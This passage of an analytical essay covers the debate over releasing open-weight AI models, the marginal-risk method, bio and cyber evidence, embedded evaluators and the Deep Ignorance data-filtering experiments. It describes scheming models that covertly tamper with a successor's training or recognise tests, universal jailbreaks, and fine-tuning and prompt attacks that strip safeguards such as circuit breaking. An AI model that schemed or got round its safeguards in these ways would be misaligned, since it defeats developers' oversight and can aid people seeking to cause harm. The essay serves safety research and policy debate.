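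### EleutherAI's reasons for release

EleutherAI made a version of the safety argument in 2021. In *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, its co-founder Connor Leahy argued that GPT-3 had already shown other well-funded groups what they could build, so EleutherAI could not contain the technology by withholding its own model. He also argued that safety researchers needed large models to study. Leahy has since become much more alarmed about AI, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He may not regret the early releases, though, because his argument concerned models no stronger than one that already existed. It gives little support to publishing a model that leads the field.

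Kapoor and colleagues give further reasons to release weights that don't depend on safety research. One company decides what a closed model may output, whereas people who download a model can adapt it to their own community or language. A hospital can run it without sending patients' records to anyone. Businesses have more suppliers to choose from. In 2023 EleutherAI joined Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and others in asking European lawmakers for lighter rules for open-source developers, and the EU's AI Act partly exempts open models.

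Scott Alexander, who describes himself as neutral on open weights, writes in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that they are the only way an AI can truly belong to its user. Otherwise, a company provides the AI as a service on its own terms and can restrict it at any time.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues' main contribution to the dispute is a method for judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if an encyclopedia has the same explanation. The method has six steps, and they tried it out on two kinds of misuse.

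| Step | Finding security flaws in software | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the threat and who would carry it out | Hackers, from individuals to states, search for flaws to exploit | People target acquaintances or public figures, alone or in online groups |
| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
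| 3. Assess existing defences | Defenders scan their own code, use several layers of security and pay for reports of flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | They knew of no case of criminals succeeding with an open model | Non-experts can now make images of a chosen person, and there are known victims |
| 5. Ask how easily new defences could work | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Some models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible |
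| 6. State assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders keep their lead in tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

They judged the added risk low for security flaws and considerable for sexual images. They also applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They said that none of the six was enough on its own to show an increase in risk, but that this did not make the studies wrong.

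The method puts the burden of proof on people who say a release is dangerous, and the evidence they need may not exist until after the release. Waiting for that evidence is reasonable when a developer can reverse its decision, but it cannot recall released weights. Each open-weight model also raises the baseline of what people "could already do", so a series of releases could each add little risk while the total grows a great deal.

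Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their method. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so it can't be used to decide whether to release a model, and it covers only dangers someone has already thought of. They also leave out AI takeover, which they call speculative. Greenblatt's arguments for and against release depend mostly on takeover, so their method doesn't cover much of his disagreement with them.

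Marginal risk is still a common way to frame the question, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations do not make the systematic comparison with existing tools that this framing requires. It adds that a comparison on release day cannot show how much harm will follow, because people may fine-tune the model later. It recommends the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for any open-weight model that exceeds the best closed ones.

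### Biology

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models did not give people significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. They also suspected that information was not the main obstacle, since an attacker must still do difficult laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues (2026) later tested the laboratory work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is the kind of evidence the fourth step requires, and it counts against the idea that those models could turn beginners into competent biologists.

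The trial is much weaker evidence about models released since. Alexander puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones, so by late 2026 people could download models stronger than any the novices used. The trial also can't show how much AI would help someone who already has laboratory experience, and with only 153 participants it couldn't rule out a small effect. A small effect would be enough for Greenblatt's estimate, which requires only a few more competent attackers worldwide.

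Alexander is less worried than Greenblatt because bioterrorists have mostly been inept. He expects AI to make attacks slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective, and he thinks governments would ban open weights after the first deaths. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no such warning. A ban would also not remove the copies people already had. Greenblatt wants developers to act earlier by filtering virology out of the training data, and guesses that this might cut the risk by a factor of two or three.

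### Cybersecurity after October 2026

Biderman is more confident about hacking. In August 2026 she said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that she saw no reason to expect wide access to AI to favour attackers over defenders "in the long run" (quoted in *Stella Biderman on The Information Bottleneck, EleutherAI, Open Source, AI Safety*, 2026). She added that giving defenders these tools was known to make the world more secure on average. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, similarly argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach.

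Two months later, a run of serious vulnerabilities emerged in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab. Some people called it "Black October". Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in his newsletter Interconnects, discusses it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions of dollars.

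These events are weak evidence against open weights. Once someone discloses a flaw, the software's developers can repair it, which fits Biderman's point about defenders. Lambert wrote on 30 October that the chaos had so far affected only organisations running large digital products. He also noted that cryptocurrency companies have a very long history of hacks, so a theft from one of them is little evidence that AI has made attacks worse.

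In a more direct test, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to lure people to the site, so finding the browser flaw is only one step in an attack.

Earlier that autumn, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April. Anthropic had restricted that model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had changed more than a month after its release. By the end of October he still largely held this view but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and difficult overhaul of how the industry maintains software.

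So far this supports Biderman more than those who predicted disaster, but only a few weeks have passed. Her claim is also about the long run, and much of the damage could come before then. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. In their conclusion about software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues likewise assumed that defenders would keep better tools and invest in using them. Giving only selected defenders the strongest models at first helps them keep that advantage, which is an argument for keeping new models closed for at least a few months.

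### Are closed models safer?

Biderman accepts that closed models are safer when it comes to sexual abuse imagery of children, but says this is the only example she knows. The 2024 paper she co-wrote gives another, fake sexual images of adults. It finds that open image generators add considerable risk in both cases because users can easily get round their limits, while companies can enforce limits on closed ones. The paper recommends action against versions tailored to produce such images and against the people who distribute them, but does not suggest trying to recall the general models.

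In other cases, she argues, keeping a model closed only hides its dangers. Some evidence supports this. The non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that monitoring may miss misuse, because criminals looking for a software flaw ask much the same questions as engineers trying to fix it.

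But "merely" is too strong. A company that learns of a jailbreak can fix its model for everyone at once, and nobody can do that for downloaded copies. A safeguard that stops most amateurs is also worth having, even if experts can beat it. Its value depends on how well it works, and outsiders usually have to take the company's word for that.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies promised to host embedded evaluators, outside testers with access like that of the company's own staff. Apollo Research (2026) argues for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*. Apollo studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. By then a scheming model might already have caused harm inside the company, for example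 by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends heavily on whether the company monitors its models properly, which testers can't learn from the model alone. And models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

This is a good answer to the view that publishing weights is enough, because it concerns what happens before the final weights exist. Fully open models with checkpoints would let outsiders study the training afterwards, but not see how a company used the model internally.

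Biderman objected to embedded evaluators in a 2026 blog post, but she also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter urging every frontier company to host them. The signatories want several evaluating organisations in each company, with the same access as senior staff who assess risks. They want evaluators to control what they publish, apart from limited and temporary redactions, and to be protected from retaliation. They also describe embedded evaluation as a complement to wider access for independent researchers. Someone could consistently support embedded evaluation on those terms and oppose weaker versions, particularly if, like Biderman, they had told the Senate forum that company-approved auditors were not enough.

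The first arrangements give her some reason for doubt. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its agreement with Apollo, under which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own controls. OpenAI will let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work, but those limits include "scoped rules of access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such schemes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions.

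Independence is another difficulty. The letter says evaluators should not belong to AI companies, do significant business with them or accept payment that depends on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replies that many of the forum's twelve member organisations share funders in the effective altruism movement and have staff who used to work in the industry. These ties mean that a small, closely connected group would be checking the companies on everyone else's behalf, whereas anyone can test an open model. The ties don't show that any finding is wrong.

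A company can also give outsiders partial access without bringing them onto its premises. In *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, OpenMined and EleutherAI describe a demonstration in which outside evaluators queried a private training dataset without seeing its sensitive contents or the model. That would let someone check a company's claims about its data without the company publishing the data, though the company would still have to agree to take part.

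### Whether to build frontier models at all

Biderman's defence of open models is compatible with serious worry about AI. She said on the August podcast that recent progress had surprised her, although she had long expected AI to advance faster than most people expected. If the aim were to make the world as safe as possible, she said, nobody should be developing frontier models, "just full stop". This view puts her closer to many of her critics than the argument over weights suggests. EleutherAI's models have never been at the frontier, and she can consistently want companies to stop building more powerful systems while wanting the existing ones open to study.

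She also said that the way to a safer world is to make AI less agentic, meaning less able to pursue goals through long series of actions on its own. This would address some of what Greenblatt fears, since a model that can't act for long without human direction could hardly copy itself and keep itself running. But it is difficult to combine with open weights, because even if a developer decides not to build an agent, anyone who downloads a capable model can connect it to other software and fine-tune it to act as one.

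## Removing dangerous knowledge before release: the Deep Ignorance experiments

A safeguard for an open-weight model has to survive fine-tuning. Refusals don't, because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. Methods that try to suppress the knowledge itself have been little more successful. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that when researchers attacked defences other people had designed, the best withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one update to the weights).

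In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing dangerous text from the pretraining data so that the model would never learn the material. An attacker would then have to teach the model the subject rather than restore something it had already learned. *Deep Ignorance* was a joint project of EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Greenblatt's proposal to filter out virology relies on the same idea.

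Biderman had the original idea and advised the team. Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI and Stephen Casper of the institute led the work. Biderman (2025) announced the work on Bluesky with a question for people who feared that large language models (LLMs) would help terrorists: "Have you tried just... not teaching LLMs about bioweapons?"

Biderman also criticizes the large AI companies in Goldman (2025), *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, saying they could easily do such research but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining because of competition and the risk of copyright claims. OpenAI had disclosed that it filtered text about hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model. But according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project, no company had explained how it filtered, how much it removed or what difference this made.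 Biderman was also tired of hearing OpenAI say that training datasets are too large for anyone to know what is in them.

The team published its models and filtering code but, as a precaution, withheld the documents it had removed. A company that filtered out truly dangerous text would have good reason to keep the filter secret as well, since others could use it to find that text. But that wouldn't justify hiding how much text it removed or how well the filtering worked.

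### How the filter works

The team worked with biology that is closely related to dangerous knowledge but harmless in itself, which let it publish most of its methods. The material came from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge that other researchers built. WMDP comes with 24,453 scientific papers on sensitive topics and 66,360 on general biology.

Filtering begins with a list of keywords. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, processed about 15,000 of the sensitive papers and picked out scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. It then checked each term for relevance to biological risk. The team dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. It needs no expensive AI chips because it only looks up words. About 92 per cent of the 410 million web documents passed this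 stage.

In a test on labelled documents, the list flagged 98 per cent of the sensitive ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Its terms include "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

A classifier can then review the flagged documents. The team trained ModernBERT, a small language model, to do this using about 198,000 labelled examples. Nearly all the WMDP examples were scientific papers, so the team had another model rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles. The classifier estimates how likely each part of a document is to be sensitive, and the filter removes the document if any part scores above about 1 per cent, a cut-off low enough to remove doubtful documents too.

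The keyword list alone removed 8.4 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent from a shorter final stage. Adding the classifier reduced the final-stage figure to 5 per cent. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, the classifier removed only about 1 per cent of the main-stage documents and 2 per cent of the final-stage ones, but the resulting model kept more of the sensitive knowledge.

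O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running the full two-stage filter took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training one model. Filtering took a larger share of machine time, occupying 80 processors for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 for training a model. But a developer needs to filter a dataset only once, and the computation required doesn't grow with the size of the model.

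### The models and the tests

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as the Pythia model of that size. The team trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more with a higher share of scientific and instructional writing. They trained the baseline model on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions, repeating a little of the filtered text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. All other settings were identical, so differences in the scores should come from the filtering. The computing contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000, which helps explain why so few outsiders run experiments like this.

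WMDP's biology test has about 1,270 questions with four options each, so guessing should score 25 per cent. But the team found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. Three other models got 405 of the questions right when they were given only the options. The team discarded those questions and kept the other 868. It also made a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model is never shown the options together, and scored it with the length-adjusted method from EleutherAI's testing software.

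The team measured general ability with MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, taken from the download page for EleutherAI's baseline model, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. Lower scores are better in the two biology columns. The last two rows include a version of circuit breaking with extra training against attacks. Circuit breaking is a safeguard added after training that teaches a model to disrupt its internal processing when a forbidden topic comes up.

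| Model | Sensitive biology, options shown | Sensitive biology, options hidden | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Keyword list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Keyword list, plus classifier in final stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 76.2 | 51.9 | 54.9 |
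| Keyword list and classifier, circuit breaking | 30.0 | 23.9 | 43.5 | 76.6 | 56.0 | 55.8 |

Filtering lowered the model's score to about the level of guessing when the answer options were hidden, but removed only about half of the baseline's lead over guessing when they were shown. The filtered models may still have been using clues in the wording of the options. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions raised the filtered and unfiltered scores by about the same two points, so the filtered models' lower scores weren't simply due to unfamiliarity with the format.

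Filtering hardly reduced the models' general ability. The largest loss in the table from filtering alone is 1.7 points on MMLU, for the model whose training data was filtered with only the keyword list. The seven-point gain on LAMBADA probably did not come from filtering, because scores on that test were unstable. The unfiltered model scored 63 per cent before the final stage of training and 47 per cent after it. Four general tests could also miss a loss of knowledge in medicine or virology, where the filter removed the most data.

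The baseline had learned little of this biology. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size that Meta trained on far more text, scored 65 per cent on the first biology test and 46 per cent on the second. The team stopped training once the baseline passed 50 per cent on the original WMDP test, to save money for the filtering experiments. The experiments therefore showed that filtering can keep a weak model from learning this material, but a stronger one might learn more from whatever traces the filter misses. The questions also test recall, which is very different from helping someone in a laboratory, as measured in the 2026 trial with novices.

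### How much fine-tuning the models withstood

The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the sensitive WMDP papers, some of which were the source of the test questions. The attack took 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens and 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. The filtered models learned some of the missing biology, but they still scored below the baseline at the end.

Circuit breaking had beaten filtering on the first biology test, but it resisted fine-tuning much less well. A small amount of fine-tuning returned the model's scores to the baseline's level. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the safeguard, though it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Many people fine-tune open-weight models for innocent purposes, and they could remove a safeguard like circuit breaking without noticing.

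O'Brien and colleagues say filtering resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training. They stopped fine-tuning at 10,000 steps, so the filtered models might have resisted for longer. But they counted a model as resistant as long as it scored below the baseline, so it could regain most of the missing knowledge and still pass. Casper went too far when he said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", because it did learn from the attack, though not enough to reach the baseline.

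10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms, and the paper acknowledges that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more for little extra money. It suggests that the real obstacle would be finding good training text, and notes that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. But that sum also paid for writing the test questions, and the papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. Truly dangerous text would presumably be harder to collect and might need experts to write it, but nobody yet knows how much protection that gives.

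### What filtering doesn't stop

A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in its prompt. To test this, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on summaries of sensitive papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but came close to the baseline when the relevant summary was in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could find such papers itself.

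Circuit breaking did stop models from using the summaries, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection across most of the attacks. But every combination failed when the team both fine-tuned the models and supplied the summaries, as an attacker with the weights could do.

The paper played this down in a footnote, on the grounds that someone with a search engine could look up the information without a model's help. O'Brien has since changed his mind. In O'Brien (2026), *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, he writes that he had been thinking of the chatbots of 2025. He knows how to program, yet AI agents now help him a great deal by running his experiments around the clock. A model might likewise be a great help to someone who already has dangerous papers and wants to use them. He worries that the paper was "too rosy" and that companies will treat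 filtering as a complete solution. Ignorance could still slow a model down, since human experts search their own field better than beginners do, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

A reader of O'Brien's posts objected that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge from the ordinary chemistry and biology it still has, and that the only way to prevent this would be to remove those subjects too or make the model worse at reasoning. The Deep Ignorance models were too weak to show whether this is right. If it is, filtering will become less effective as models become more capable and the need for it grows.

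Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. Other researchers had trained small models on text with toxic and harmful writing removed. O'Brien and colleagues attacked one of these models and found that, compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to fine-tune into obeying harmful requests and much easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model can be rude or obedient without any specific knowledge.

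Teaching the model falsehoods did not help either. The team had Claude rewrite the sensitive papers with wrong information and added them to the final stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. The team suspects that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

Other groups have had mixed results. Anthropic published a filtering study that O'Brien describes as similar to his own, while OpenAI found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that success may depend on the details of the filtering, and that removing a whole scientific field seems to have a more lasting effect than removing a narrow topic. They add that results are hard to compare because companies often don't report how much text they removed. This supports Biderman's complaint, because without that information outsiders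 can't tell whether OpenAI's filter was too weak or the method fails in larger models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar on a much larger model. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, so that releasing it would not add to what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

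| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5 |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but reversed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The headline of Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) is true only in comparison with a version the public never got. Compared with the model people could already download from Moonshot, hacking ability more than doubled. O'Brien thinks the results look weak and fears that most people will remember only the headline. By the marginal risk standard, the release looks less serious because DeepSeek's model exists, though that model scored only slightly higher.

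This was not a fair test of Deep Ignorance. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining is therefore probably still there, whereas Biderman's idea was to prevent the model from learning it at all. Moonshot's figures are also for the model as released, and someone could fine-tune it on the kind of material the company left out.

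Hacking may be harder to filter than biology. Finding and exploiting a flaw takes much the same skills as writing and repairing software, and Moonshot was working hard to improve those skills in its model. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and O'Brien wants to find out whether a model can lose its knowledge of attacks and still be a good programmer. Moonshot's result suggests that removing the obvious material late in training isn't enough.

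### What other safeguards need

*Open Technical Problems* describes sixteen unsolved problems in protecting open-weight models. Biderman discussed drafts with its authors but did not co-write it. The most urgent need after Deep Ignorance is a safeguard that stops a model from using dangerous information in its prompt and that fine-tuning can't undo. No such safeguard exists yet.

Better testing would be easier to achieve. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, sometimes in a sentence or two. Only gpt-oss came with published tests of what happens when someone fine-tunes the model to do harm. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them, but users can't tell. Casper and colleagues also want tests to cover other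 kinds of tampering, such as merging two models or deleting parts of one, because a safeguard that survives one attack can fail against another.

Developers could also release models in stages, giving a limited group access first and watching for misuse while they can still change their plans. Another proposal is to let people download most of a model while the company keeps the rest on its own computers. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part of a small model, but nobody knows how hard this would be with a large one. Once the full weights are public, a hidden mark in them could help researchers trace copies, but ordinary changes such as fine-tuning or compression can erase current marks.

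Another line of research would let a developer prove mathematically that it had left certain text out of training, without showing anyone the data. That would partly address Biderman's complaint about secrecy, but the method still requires far too much computation for models with billions of parameters and trillions of tokens of training text.
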